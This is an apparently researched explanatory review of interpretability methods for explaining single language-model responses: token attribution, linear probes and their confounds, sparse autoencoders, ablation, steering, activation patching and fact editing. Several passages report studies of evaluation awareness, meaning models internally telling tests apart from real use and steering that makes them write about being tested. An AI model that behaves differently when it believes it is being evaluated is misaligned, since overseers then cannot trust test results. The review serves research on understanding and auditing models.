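Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, start from the problem of zero gradients. An output can be flat for tiny changes to a token and still change a lot when we remove the token. Their score for token i combines three quantities:

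Attr(i) = Mᵢ · (β Cᵢ + γ Iᵢ)

Mᵢ estimates how much information flows from token i to the position where the model makes its prediction. Cᵢ uses second derivatives (the Hessian) to measure curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. Iᵢ measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift when HETA masks token i. The weights β and γ were both 0.5 in the experiments.

In one test, the researchers built 2,000 prompts, each joining a story extract to a science passage that contained the answer to a question. A good method should give its scores to the science passage. With the model GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80, the next-best method 3.60 and integrated gradients −0.34. These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper defines the measure as one share of the total minus another, which can't exceed 1. The order of the methods is probably more reliable than the gaps between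 their scores.

This test also assumes that the model used the words it should have used, which is reasonable for a science question. But when a response is strange, the model may well have relied on words that should have been irrelevant, so a method that favours sensible-looking evidence could be misleading.

HETA's three quantities are also all zero or positive, so a high score doesn't show whether the token made the response more or less likely. To call an association positive, we still have to compare probabilities. The curvature term also measures each token separately. In the example where either word is enough, HETA would give both words a score of zero, because f changes in a straight line as we vary one word, which makes the curvature zero, and masking one word changes nothing. HETA also needs more time and memory than simpler methods, especially on long texts.

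### Scoring concepts instead of tokens

Methods that score every token often give high scores to words such as "the" and "is", partly because removing them breaks the grammar. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) presents ConceptX, a method that scores only words with substantial content. ConceptX can replace a word with a neutral alternative suggested by another language model, which keeps the sentence grammatical. It then measures how close the model's new reply is in meaning to the original reply, or to a chosen idea such as "woman". Because it compares meanings, it can treat "school bus driver" and "driver of a school bus" as nearly the same response.

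To test ConceptX, the researchers wrote 240 instructions that tend to produce stereotyped answers and added "You are a woman." or "You are a man." to each. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second more than half the time in all three models. TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for tokens, did so less than 10% of the time. This is encouraging because the researchers knew which word they had added. However, the comparison somewhat favors ConceptX, which leaves out function words and so has fewer words to rank. The stereotyped answers also may not all have depended on the gender word.

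A method that skips function words can miss the trigger. ConceptX scores only concepts, while TokenSHAP also scores words such as "not" and "without". In a test on film reviews, Gemma 3 relied on such words, and deleting TokenSHAP's top-scoring word changed the measured sentiment more than deleting the top word from any version of ConceptX. With Mistral, ConceptX did slightly better. A prompt such as "Do not think of Guam" therefore needs both kinds of score, because concept scores could identify "Guam" but couldn't show whether "not" made a difference.

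### Explaining a response without running the model

All these methods run the model on the prompt being explained. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues try to avoid this in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026). They collect about 20,000 responses from a model and train a smaller network, the surrogate, to give a low number (an "energy") to prompts and responses that belong together and a high number to mismatched ones. They then use the surrogate to train a third network that selects the prompt sentences most relevant to a given sentence of the response. After training, this third network needs no further queries to the original model. LIME needs about 1,000 queries per prompt in their setting, so the surrogate method uses fewer queries in total after about 20 prompts.

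But this method never tests how the original model responds when a sentence is removed from this prompt. The researchers describe their attributions as observational rather than causal. The surrogate has learned which sentences usually go together, and that pattern is least likely to hold for an unusual response. The surrogate might select the sentence that would normally lead to such a response and miss the one that actually did.

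They compared the methods on short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. They scored each method by how well a sentence of the biography survived when the prompt contained only the selected facts, minus how well it survived without them. LIME did better than the surrogate on all three measures. The difference was small when they checked whether the new text implied the old sentence (0.131 against 0.108 for Llama 3.1) and large when they used the sentence's probability (0.421 against 0.124). Simple word matching scored 0.725 on probability, presumably because the biographies mostly restate the facts. The surrogate may be good enough for finding candidates across thousands of prompts, but we should test them by running the real model.

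### Stating the question first

Even a good method can answer the wrong question. Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a language model have no fixed meaning until we make five choices, which he calls an Attribution Contract:

- the number to explain, such as a probability or its logarithm
- what to hold fixed
- which output to explain, such as one token or a whole reply
- the process by which the model generates text
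- which features can receive a score

His example is a model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." If we score every earlier token for its contribution to "noir", most of the score goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If we hold the French words fixed and score only the prompt, most of it goes to "black". We could also explain the whole French sentence in terms of the prompt. All three answers can be correct, even though the model, the text and the attribution method are the same each time.

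Nguyen ran integrated gradients on 120 questions from a public dataset, with answers of up to 16 tokens. When every earlier token could receive a score, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total and the question received 25%. General instructions received 10%, and formatting tokens received the remaining 36%, much of it on the token that marks the start of the text.

The tokens a model has already written help to predict the next one, but the prompt may have led the model to write those tokens. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from scores like these that the question mattered less than the model's earlier output. For example, if a summary contains an invented fact, the preceding words of the summary may get the highest scores, even though a passage in the source document led the model to invent it.

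Excluding the model's own tokens changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same. The ranking also changed with the quantity being explained. Rankings based on a token's probability and on the logarithm of that probability had a correlation of 0.47, although a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together.

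For "school bus driver", it makes sense to explain the log-probability of "school", score only the prompt, and hold any earlier output fixed. Explaining "driver" would mostly show that it follows "school bus". If the model wrote out reasoning first, we would need to explain the first mention of buses in that reasoning instead.

### What the scores cannot settle

There is also a mathematical limit on what we can infer from scores. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear means that if we add two models' outputs, the scores add too. According to Nguyen's summary, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some clearly specified tasks, such as detecting whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore, or finding a change to the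 input that would change the model's decision.

With the yellow prompt, for example, we can't tell from the scores whether the response would stay the same if we replaced "yellow" and kept "driving". It would if either word alone is enough, and it would not if both are needed, but each word gets the same score in both cases.

We can test whether "yellow" made the difference by replacing it and running the model again. The theorem doesn't apply to this test, which measures the effect directly instead of inferring it from scores. The test covers only the replacements we try, and we can't try every combination in a long prompt, so attribution is useful for deciding what to try first. Nguyen points out that integrated gradients isn't complete on his mixture-of-experts model, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply there. That doesn't make the scores more trustworthy, but his rankings usually beat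 random ones when he removed tokens, which is a reason to trust them more, at least for that task.

### Was the link stored or worked out?

Suppose attribution gives high scores to "yellow" and "driving", and direct tests confirm that the model answers "school bus driver" only when both words are present. We have then located the trigger. One model might give this answer because training linked those two words with school buses. Another might combine two separate facts, that school buses are yellow and that drivers drive them, to find a job that suits the man. If both models give the same probabilities for every version of the prompt, every perturbation method will give them the same scores, because these methods use only those probabilities.

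Gradient methods use the model's internal arithmetic but reduce it to one number per token. That number doesn't show whether the model retrieved a stored link, worked the answer out, or copied a word. In a prompt that asks for "florbine", the word "florbine" would get a high score even though the model has no stored association with it. Well-chosen prompts can make some inferences less plausible, as when Chen and colleagues split the koala prompt between two people. But to find out how "yellow" leads to school buses, we have to examine the activations between them. Attribution narrows down which tokens to start from.

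## Can the association be read from the model's internal activity?

The activations at one token in one layer are a list of numbers, often thousands of them, with no labels such as "school bus". To find out whether a concept was active between the prompt and the response, we need a way to translate these numbers into terms we recognise. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples.

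### How a linear probe works

Suppose that a model answers an English message in Russian, and someone guesses that the message led the model to treat the user as a native Russian speaker. To build a probe for this concept, we collect messages by native Russian speakers, which we label 1, and messages by other people, which we label 0. We run the model on each message and record the activations h at a fixed place, usually the last token of the message in one chosen layer. The probe computes

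p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and the sigmoid turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If h had only three activations, a trained probe might have w = (1.5, −1, 2) and b = −2. For a message with h = (2, 1, 0.5), the sum is 3 − 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, and p is 0.73. For a message with h = (0.5, 1.5, 0), the sum is −2.75 and p is 0.06.

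Training the probe means choosing w and b to minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖², summing over the labelled messages

where y is the label and the last term penalises large weights. The language model's own weights stay the same throughout.

We then have to test the probe on messages outside the training set. With 1,000 messages and 4,000 activations per message, a linear probe can almost always separate the training messages perfectly, even if the labels are random. The test messages should also differ in kind from the training messages. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same formula and tests each probe on types of scenario that weren't in its training set, so that a shared template can't inflate the score.

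### What the Russian-speaker probe might detect instead

A probe will use anything that separates the two groups of messages, so the training set has to break the link between the concept and its usual companions:

| What else might separate the groups | What the training set needs |
|---|---|
| Cyrillic letters or Russian words | Messages entirely in English |
| Subjects such as Moscow or Russian food | Russian speakers on other subjects, and other people on Russian ones |
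| Mistakes such as leaving out "the" | Speakers of Polish, Chinese and other languages without articles |
| Statements such as "I'm from Russia" | Russian speakers who don't mention where they come from |
| Length, layout or source | Messages of similar length from the same website |

Confounds like these can let a probe score almost perfectly while detecting the wrong thing. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. One probe, trained on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, classified 98.8% of exam questions and none of the real chat messages as tests. But the probe had learned the format, since it also classified as tests 94.5% of the chat messages that Devbunova had rewritten as exam-style questions.

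A second probe, trained on both kinds of prompt in both formats, made this mistake only 7.2% of the time. But it may have learned to recognize the subjects people raise in one collection of chats rather than testing itself, because all its examples of ordinary use, rewritten or not, came from that collection.

The text may also reveal the answer so plainly that the activations add no information. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares the accuracy of probes with a "floor", the accuracy of a classifier that uses only simple properties of the text, such as counts of short word sequences. One set of published probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama 2 model's activations with 94 to 98% accuracy, and the text classifier reached 92 to 98%. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal these attributes, so the accuracies don't show whether the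 model represents its users.

Everything a model can infer about a user comes from the text, so we can't remove every clue from the Russian-speaker messages. But we can train the probe on one kind of clue, such as missing articles, and test it on another, such as fluent messages that mention a childhood in Omsk. Word counts from the first set would be little use in the second, so success would suggest that the model links both kinds of clue to the same concept.

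Garg found this pattern in published probes for whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons of numbers, the text classifier scored 49% on Spanish–English translations, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 97%. The probes therefore closed (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the text classifier's score and a perfect score.

### When the probe learns the property itself

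A powerful probe could learn to recognise native Russian speakers even if the language model had never associated their typical mistakes with Russian. Activations usually contain enough information to identify the words in the prompt, so the probe could learn from labelled examples which mistakes Russian speakers tend to make.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo couldn't have learned these labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which label went with which word. They then calculated

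selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe could have learned almost any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

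*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when a probe has low selectivity, we can't tell whether it succeeded by exploiting something irrelevant. The property may still be present in the activations.

A probe's control has to test for the shortcut we suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. For the Russian-speaker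 probe, we could train a control on labels shuffled among messages on the same subject. If the real probe did no better than this control, it would probably be detecting the subject.

### Present, used, or the cause of this reply

A well-controlled probe shows that the activations contain information about the user's native language. It does not show that the model uses this information when it writes, or that the information caused a particular reply, though people often assume both.

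Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found that a model's internal activity can contain the right answer even when the model answers wrongly. Their prompts gave one key the value "apple" and another the value "banana", with hundreds of filler tokens after each, and then asked for the first value. Using cases where the small model Qwen2.5-3B gave a wrong value, they trained a linear probe on its last layer. The probe recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. From the probe alone, we would have expected the model to answer correctly in those cases.

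A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to where information matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe that was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, but changing the activations along the direction under study had its largest effect at layer 5.

To find out whether a model uses the information, we have to change the information and see whether the replies change. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports such a test for users' intentions. Changing the model's internal representation of the user's intent, while keeping the request the same, changed whether the model refused. Models therefore use some of what they infer about users. But even if a model often uses information about the user's native language, a particular Russian reply could have another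 cause, such as an instruction to answer in Russian that the user never saw.

### Testing for evaluation awareness in six models

We could try to check a probe by looking for the concept in what the model writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tried this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, where they studied the ability of six models with 7 to 49 billion weights to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

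Their probe is simpler than the sigmoid version. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording, such as "You are talking to a real user:" versus "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". For each layer, they averaged the difference in activations across the pairs and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction v. The score of a new prompt is v · h.

The probe was tested on 100 questions from MASK, a test of honesty, and 100 real chat messages. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen MASK question gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen chat message. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored above 0.7 at each model's best layer, while random directions scored about 0.5 at every layer.

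This is fairly good evidence that the models encode some difference between the two groups. But an AUROC of 0.7 means the probe gets three in ten comparisons wrong, and picking the best of dozens of layers inflates the result. The probe beat the random-direction control, but a direction that tracked topic or length would too. The matched pairs make that explanation less likely. In one model, Nemotron, however, averaging the probe's scores over the whole prompt gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers. The probe ranked the groups the wrong way round in those layers, so it may have been tracking something other than testing.

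The researchers then sampled three outputs for each of 1,000 MASK questions and had GPT-5.4 grade from 0 to 3 how clearly each output showed awareness of being in a test. In every model, at least 93.9% of outputs got a 0. The probe's scores were barely related to these grades from prompt to prompt. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation stayed below 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Mutual information, which also detects less regular relationships, stayed below 0.04 nats.

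The correlation was low partly because so few grades were above zero. If 5% of outputs get a positive grade, even a probe that ranked exactly those outputs highest would reach a correlation of only about 0.38 (√(3 × 0.05 × 0.95)). All 1,000 prompts also came from a test, which left less variation for the probe to detect.

The comparison with random directions is therefore more informative. In four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation was below that of the random directions. In the other two it was slightly higher, at 0.188 against 0.134 in Qwen3-32B and 0.159 against 0.124 in Olmo3-7B. But adding the probe's direction to the activations raised the average grade in three models, by about 0.2 to 1.5 points. So adding a direction can change what a model writes even when the direction's natural variation doesn't predict the writing. For the Russian reply, this means we can't tell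 whether a concept was active from whether the model mentions it.

### Readings that need no labels

A probe can only find a concept that someone thought to label. The logit lens avoids this by using weights that the model already has. After its last layer, a model multiplies the activations by a matrix U to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to the activations h of an earlier layer:

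probabilities = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activations as the model does before its final step, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Each row of U is a ready-made probe for one token. At the end of "He likes yellow. He works as a", the most probable token might be "painter" at layer 15 and "school" from layer 25 onwards.

That would show roughly where in the model the answer forms, but not whether "yellow" triggered it. The method also works one token at a time, and no single token means "the user is a native Russian speaker". Early layers may encode information in a form that U can't decode properly, so a nonsensical reading isn't evidence that the concept is absent.

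Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that have no token of their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

The directions d are the same for every prompt. Each f is zero or positive and gives the strength of one direction at one token. Training minimises the error in rebuilding h plus a penalty on the total of the f values, so most f values end up at zero. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer model. If a feature for school buses becomes active soon after "yellow", that activation may reflect the learned association between the two.

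But the names given to features can be wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text unrelated to religion. Different teams also found different features in the same model.

Features are still useful for checking what a probe relies on. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe for the model Gemma 2, which had been told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They ranked 16,384 features by the weight the probe gives them, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

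Removing features that ranked high in both changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Repeating the test on five samples of the data gave a smaller gap between the first two groups (10.5% against 5.9%), but the order was the same each time. Much of the probe's weight was therefore on activity that had little effect on the answers.

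### Do single neurons have one meaning?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because each neuron, a unit in a layer, seemed to respond to unrelated things. But in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main concept.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, which researchers had taken as a sign that it mixed unrelated things arbitrarily. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his alternative explanation, that the neuron detects a pointed V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes move its activity in the opposite direction. Cammarata counts a neuron's two directions, or poles, separately. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7%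 have two related ones, and 2 to 4% are still unexplained.

Many reactions compared the 90% with the roughly 2% of neurons that Cammarata's team could interpret in 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the two figures aren't comparable. The earlier one came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the figure for that model rose from 1.7% of neurons to about 70% of a random sample of 500. This is still a large increase, but the newer figure counts neurons with one main meaning, which may be an easier standard.

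Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still look mixed. He also doubts that explaining neurons one by one guarantees a complete picture, because neurons may together do something that none of their separate meanings would suggest. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. In November, Goodfire followed up with written descriptions of neurons that predicted with 95% accuracy when they would fire. One such neuron fires on the percent sign in talk of "the 1%" who control wealth. The accuracy of these descriptions makes it more credible that we can describe many neurons well, but it doesn't answer Nanda's point about combinations.

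What we count as one meaning matters a lot when we want to explain a single response. Cammarata describes a neuron that came to detect "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", and treats these as offshoots of one concept. If that neuron fires, we can't tell from that alone whether the model has encoded home repairs or the letters "iy".

### What an active concept adds to the guess

If the Russian-speaker probe passes the checks above and its training included activations from the middle of messages, we can apply it at each token of the message that got the Russian reply. If the probe's probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 at one phrase, and stays low when we replace that phrase, we have evidence that the phrase activated the concept. We should take these readings before the reply begins, because once the reply contains Russian words, the probe may be detecting those.

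If the model replied in Russian because the prompt led it to treat the user as a Russian speaker, then the concept "Russian speaker" must have been active between the prompt and the reply. Finding no trace of it at any layer or token would count against this guess but not refute it, since a linear probe can miss information that the model encodes in a more complicated way. The guess about the school bus driver doesn't require a concept in between, because a link could run directly from "yellow" to a higher score for "school".

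But an active concept doesn't by itself show that an association produced the response. The model may have inferred the user's background from several clues together, without having learned to associate any one of them with Russian speakers. The concept and the reply may also have a common cause. For example, a Russian street name in the message could activate the concept and separately make Russian words more probable. To rule this out, we would have to suppress the concept while leaving the street name in the prompt, and see whether the model still answers in Russian.

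## Does changing the internal activity change the response?

Anyone with access to a model's weights can pause it partway through its computation, overwrite some activations and let it continue. For example, if a Russian street name led to a Russian reply by activating the concept "Russian speaker", suppressing that concept should make a Russian reply less likely. Researchers mostly use three such interventions. Ablation removes activity, steering adds it, and activation patching copies it from one run of the model into another.

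### Removing and adding activity

The simplest form of ablation sets some activations to zero. The model may never produce zero at that point, so researchers often replace the activations with their average over many prompts, or with their values from another prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists these options as zero, mean and resample ablation.

To remove one concept and leave the rest, we can ablate a direction. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents "Russian speaker", perhaps taken from a probe, we replace the activations h with

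h′ = h − (v · h) v

With only two activations, h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), v · h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). Now v · h′ is 0, so nothing along that direction reaches the later layers. Steering adds the direction instead:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Heidari and colleagues used steering when they added their probe's direction and the models wrote more about being in a test.

Ablation tells us more than steering does about the cause of a particular reply, because it starts from the run we want to explain. If steering towards "Russian speaker" produces Russian text, the direction can have that effect, but the original reply may have had another cause. Ablation can also mislead, because the direction might carry something more general, such as the ability to write Russian at all. We should check that the model can still answer in Russian on request with the direction removed, and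 that removing random directions doesn't have the same effect.

### Patching a fact, step by step

Activation patching compares runs of the same model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses a version called causal tracing, which takes three runs.

In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and we save its activations at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, we add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model loses much of the information about which building the prompt mentions. In the restored run, we add the noise again but overwrite the activations at one token in one layer with the saved clean ones, then let the later layers compute as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activations carry enough information to produce it.

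The share of the effect that we have restored is

share = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where each p is the probability of "Seattle" in that run. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. Suppose that restoring a middle layer at the last token of "Space Needle" raises it to 0.60. The share is then 0.599 / 0.922, or about 65%. If restoring the same layer at "in" only raises it to 0.02, the share there is about 2%. The shares needn't add up to 100%, because activations in several layers can carry the same information.

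Some high shares are trivial. Restoring all the subject's embeddings just undoes the noise, and restoring the final token's activations in the last layer copies the answer. The informative results come from the layers in between.

We can also corrupt a prompt by changing a word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends pairs of prompts that differ in a controlled way, such as "He likes yellow. He works as a" and the same prompt with "pink". Suppose "school bus driver" has a probability of 0.20 with "yellow" and 0.01 with "pink", a difference of 0.19. If copying the activations at "yellow" in layer 10 into the run with "pink" raises the probability to 0.16, it restores 0.15 of that difference, or 79%.

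This would show where the model carries the effect of "yellow", but not whether it has stored a link between "yellow" and school buses. Patching could restore a copied word such as "florbine" just as well.

### Necessary and sufficient parts

Restoring an activation in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the response back. Ablating or corrupting it in the clean run tests whether it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows why the two tests can disagree, using an imaginary circuit in which components A and B both feed into C. Suppose A responds to "yellow", B responds to "driving", and C makes "school bus driver" more likely:

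| How C works | Restoring A alone in the corrupted run | Breaking A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | The response disappears |
| Either A or B is enough | The response returns | No effect |

Doing both tests therefore distinguishes two cases that Shapley values and integrated gradients scored identically. Doing only one test can miss real components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes an automated search that restores components one at a time. If C needs both A and B, restoring A changes nothing, so the search discards A as irrelevant but leaves it restored. The response then returns when the search restores B, so the search reports only B.

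*From Approximation to Emergence* counts evidence as strong when restoring a component brings the behaviour back, ablating it destroys the behaviour, a simpler circuit containing it preserves the behaviour, and these effects hold for new prompts.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, search directly for small sets of neurons that are sufficient for an output. Their method makes altered copies of a prompt and records the neurons' activations on each. It ranks the neurons by their estimated contributions in attribution graphs (diagrams of influences inside the model). Then it fixes the top neuron at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation and measures how often the model still gives its original output when the prompt changes. It adds more neurons if they help, until the output stays the same at least 90% of the time, and then removes any that aren't needed.

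In Gemma 2, fixing the neurons selected by WASD, an average of 2.8, kept the output the same for 92.6% of altered fact prompts. Fixing the ten neurons with the largest contributions did so for only 50.3%. This comparison favours WASD because its search optimises this measure. The paper also doesn't report how often the output stays the same with no neurons fixed. That rate could be high, since some of the changes were as mild as adding "Note that" to the start of the prompt. On prompts about the sentiment of sentences, fixing the ten neurons with the largest contributions kept the output the same less often than fixing the top three (31% against 46%), so forcing neurons to high values probably disrupts the model.

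Yu and colleagues also used four Chinese prompts to find neurons that were sufficient for Chinese output. When they fixed these neurons at 6.5 times their usual maximum and gave the model English prompts, 89.4% of its completions were in Chinese, compared with 60.4% when they used prompting alone. Finding similar neurons for Russian would show one way to make the model write Russian. But those neurons might have played no part in the Russian reply we want to explain, and they almost certainly didn't fire that strongly when the model wrote it. To find out whether the reply depended on them, we would have to ablate them in the original run.

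### Where causal tracing located facts

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the model's answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original activity in layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of these points.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. At the last subject token, restoring only the MLPs' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention recovered 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies these facts to the end of the prompt.

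Since the weights are what store a fact, they tested this idea by editing weights. Their method, ROME, treats one of an MLP's weight matrices, W, as a memory. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject, and the product Wk is what the memory returns. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds an output v* that makes "Paris" likely, and then changes W so that the key k* for the Space Needle returns it:

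Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here Λ is proportional to the gap between v* and the old output Wk*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which lets ROME make the change while disturbing other memories as little as possible. In a test with 10,000 facts, the model gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time after editing, up from 22.2%.

Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing for 652 facts in another model, GPT-J, and found almost no relationship. Successful editing therefore doesn't confirm that tracing found where the model stores facts. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. When they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing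 or strengthening a fact, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that many layers could store the same fact, and that an edit to one layer can override the others. Tracing might therefore correctly show where the model stores a fact, even though it doesn't predict where editing works best. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) still describes tracing as a central method. But a successful edit is weak evidence of where a link was. If we edited layer 6 and the model stopped connecting yellow with school buses, the original link might still have been in layer 12.

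### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

Meng and colleagues traced facts that the model got right and assumed it had recalled them. But a model can get a fact right without recalling it, for example by guessing Astrid Lindgren's country from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 prompts that researchers often use to study recall and that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. A shortcut like this could have produced the answer for 510 of them, and 365 concerned subjects that were probably too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact.

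They then tested whether tracing gives different results depending on how the model reached its answer, which is close to what we want to know about the school bus driver. They sorted prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models into four cases:

| Case | How they chose the prompts | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Openings of Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in" … "the" |
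| Guesswork | Obscure subjects, with an answer that the model ranks in its top three for only one wording of the prompt | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" … "Russia" |
| Shallow heuristics | Invented subjects, with an answer in the top three for at least five wordings and one kind of shortcut available | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" … "Japan" |
| Exact recall | Better-known subjects, with a correct answer in the top three for at least five wordings and no shortcut detected | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" … "Singapore" |

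A threshold of 1,000 on a score based on Wikipedia page views separated obscure subjects from better-known ones. A model can't have memorised facts about invented people, so if it gives the same answer about one under many wordings, it must be using something else.

They looked for three shortcuts. The answer might repeat part of the subject, as when the model said that "Olre Hellspirit" was originally from "Hell". The name might suggest a place, which they checked by asking the model where the name is common. The wording might also suggest the answer regardless of the subject, which they checked by replacing the subject with a word such as "He" or "She". They counted either of the last two shortcuts as available if the model's answer was among its ten most likely tokens in that check.

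Of the four cases traced, only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, where Meng and colleagues had located recall. For generic text and guesswork, late layers at the prompt's final token mattered most. For heuristics, no single position stood out, although the last subject token mattered more than it did for generic text.

The researchers also traced a mixture of prompts that the model answered by exact recall, heuristics or guesswork, in nearly equal parts. The average again showed the recall peak, even though the model didn't use exact recall for 67% of the prompts. An average over many prompts can therefore look like recall when the model recalled only a minority of the answers.

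Next, they blocked the final token from taking in information from the subject. For GPT-2 XL, this cut the answer's probability by up to about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text, but had little effect for heuristics. The small effect is surprising for shortcuts that depend on the subject's name, but the average for heuristics also includes prompts whose wording alone suggests the answer.

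Finally, they trained a small neural network to identify the case from the tracing results for a single prompt. It was right 72 to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This method could eventually help classify individual responses, but it would need to be more accurate.

It also learned from labels that may be wrong. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects, such as linking "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, for which the researchers detected no shortcut. The exact-recall prompts could also involve shortcuts that the researchers missed. The tracing results also depended on how probable the answer was, so some of the differences between cases may reflect the model's confidence.

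The link between yellow and school buses, if it exists, resembles the shallow heuristics more than exact recall, because it isn't a fact about the man in the prompt. Heuristics are learned associations too, so if we traced the school bus prompt and found no peak in the middle-layer MLPs, that would be little evidence against the guess.

### When extra context changes which fact comes out

Jiang and colleagues call it context hijacking when added text, such as "Do not think of Guam", changes which fact the model retrieves without changing the facts themselves. The effect grew as they repeated the sentence, up to five times. A version of the Gemma model trained to follow instructions handled "not" somewhat better, but they could still hijack it.

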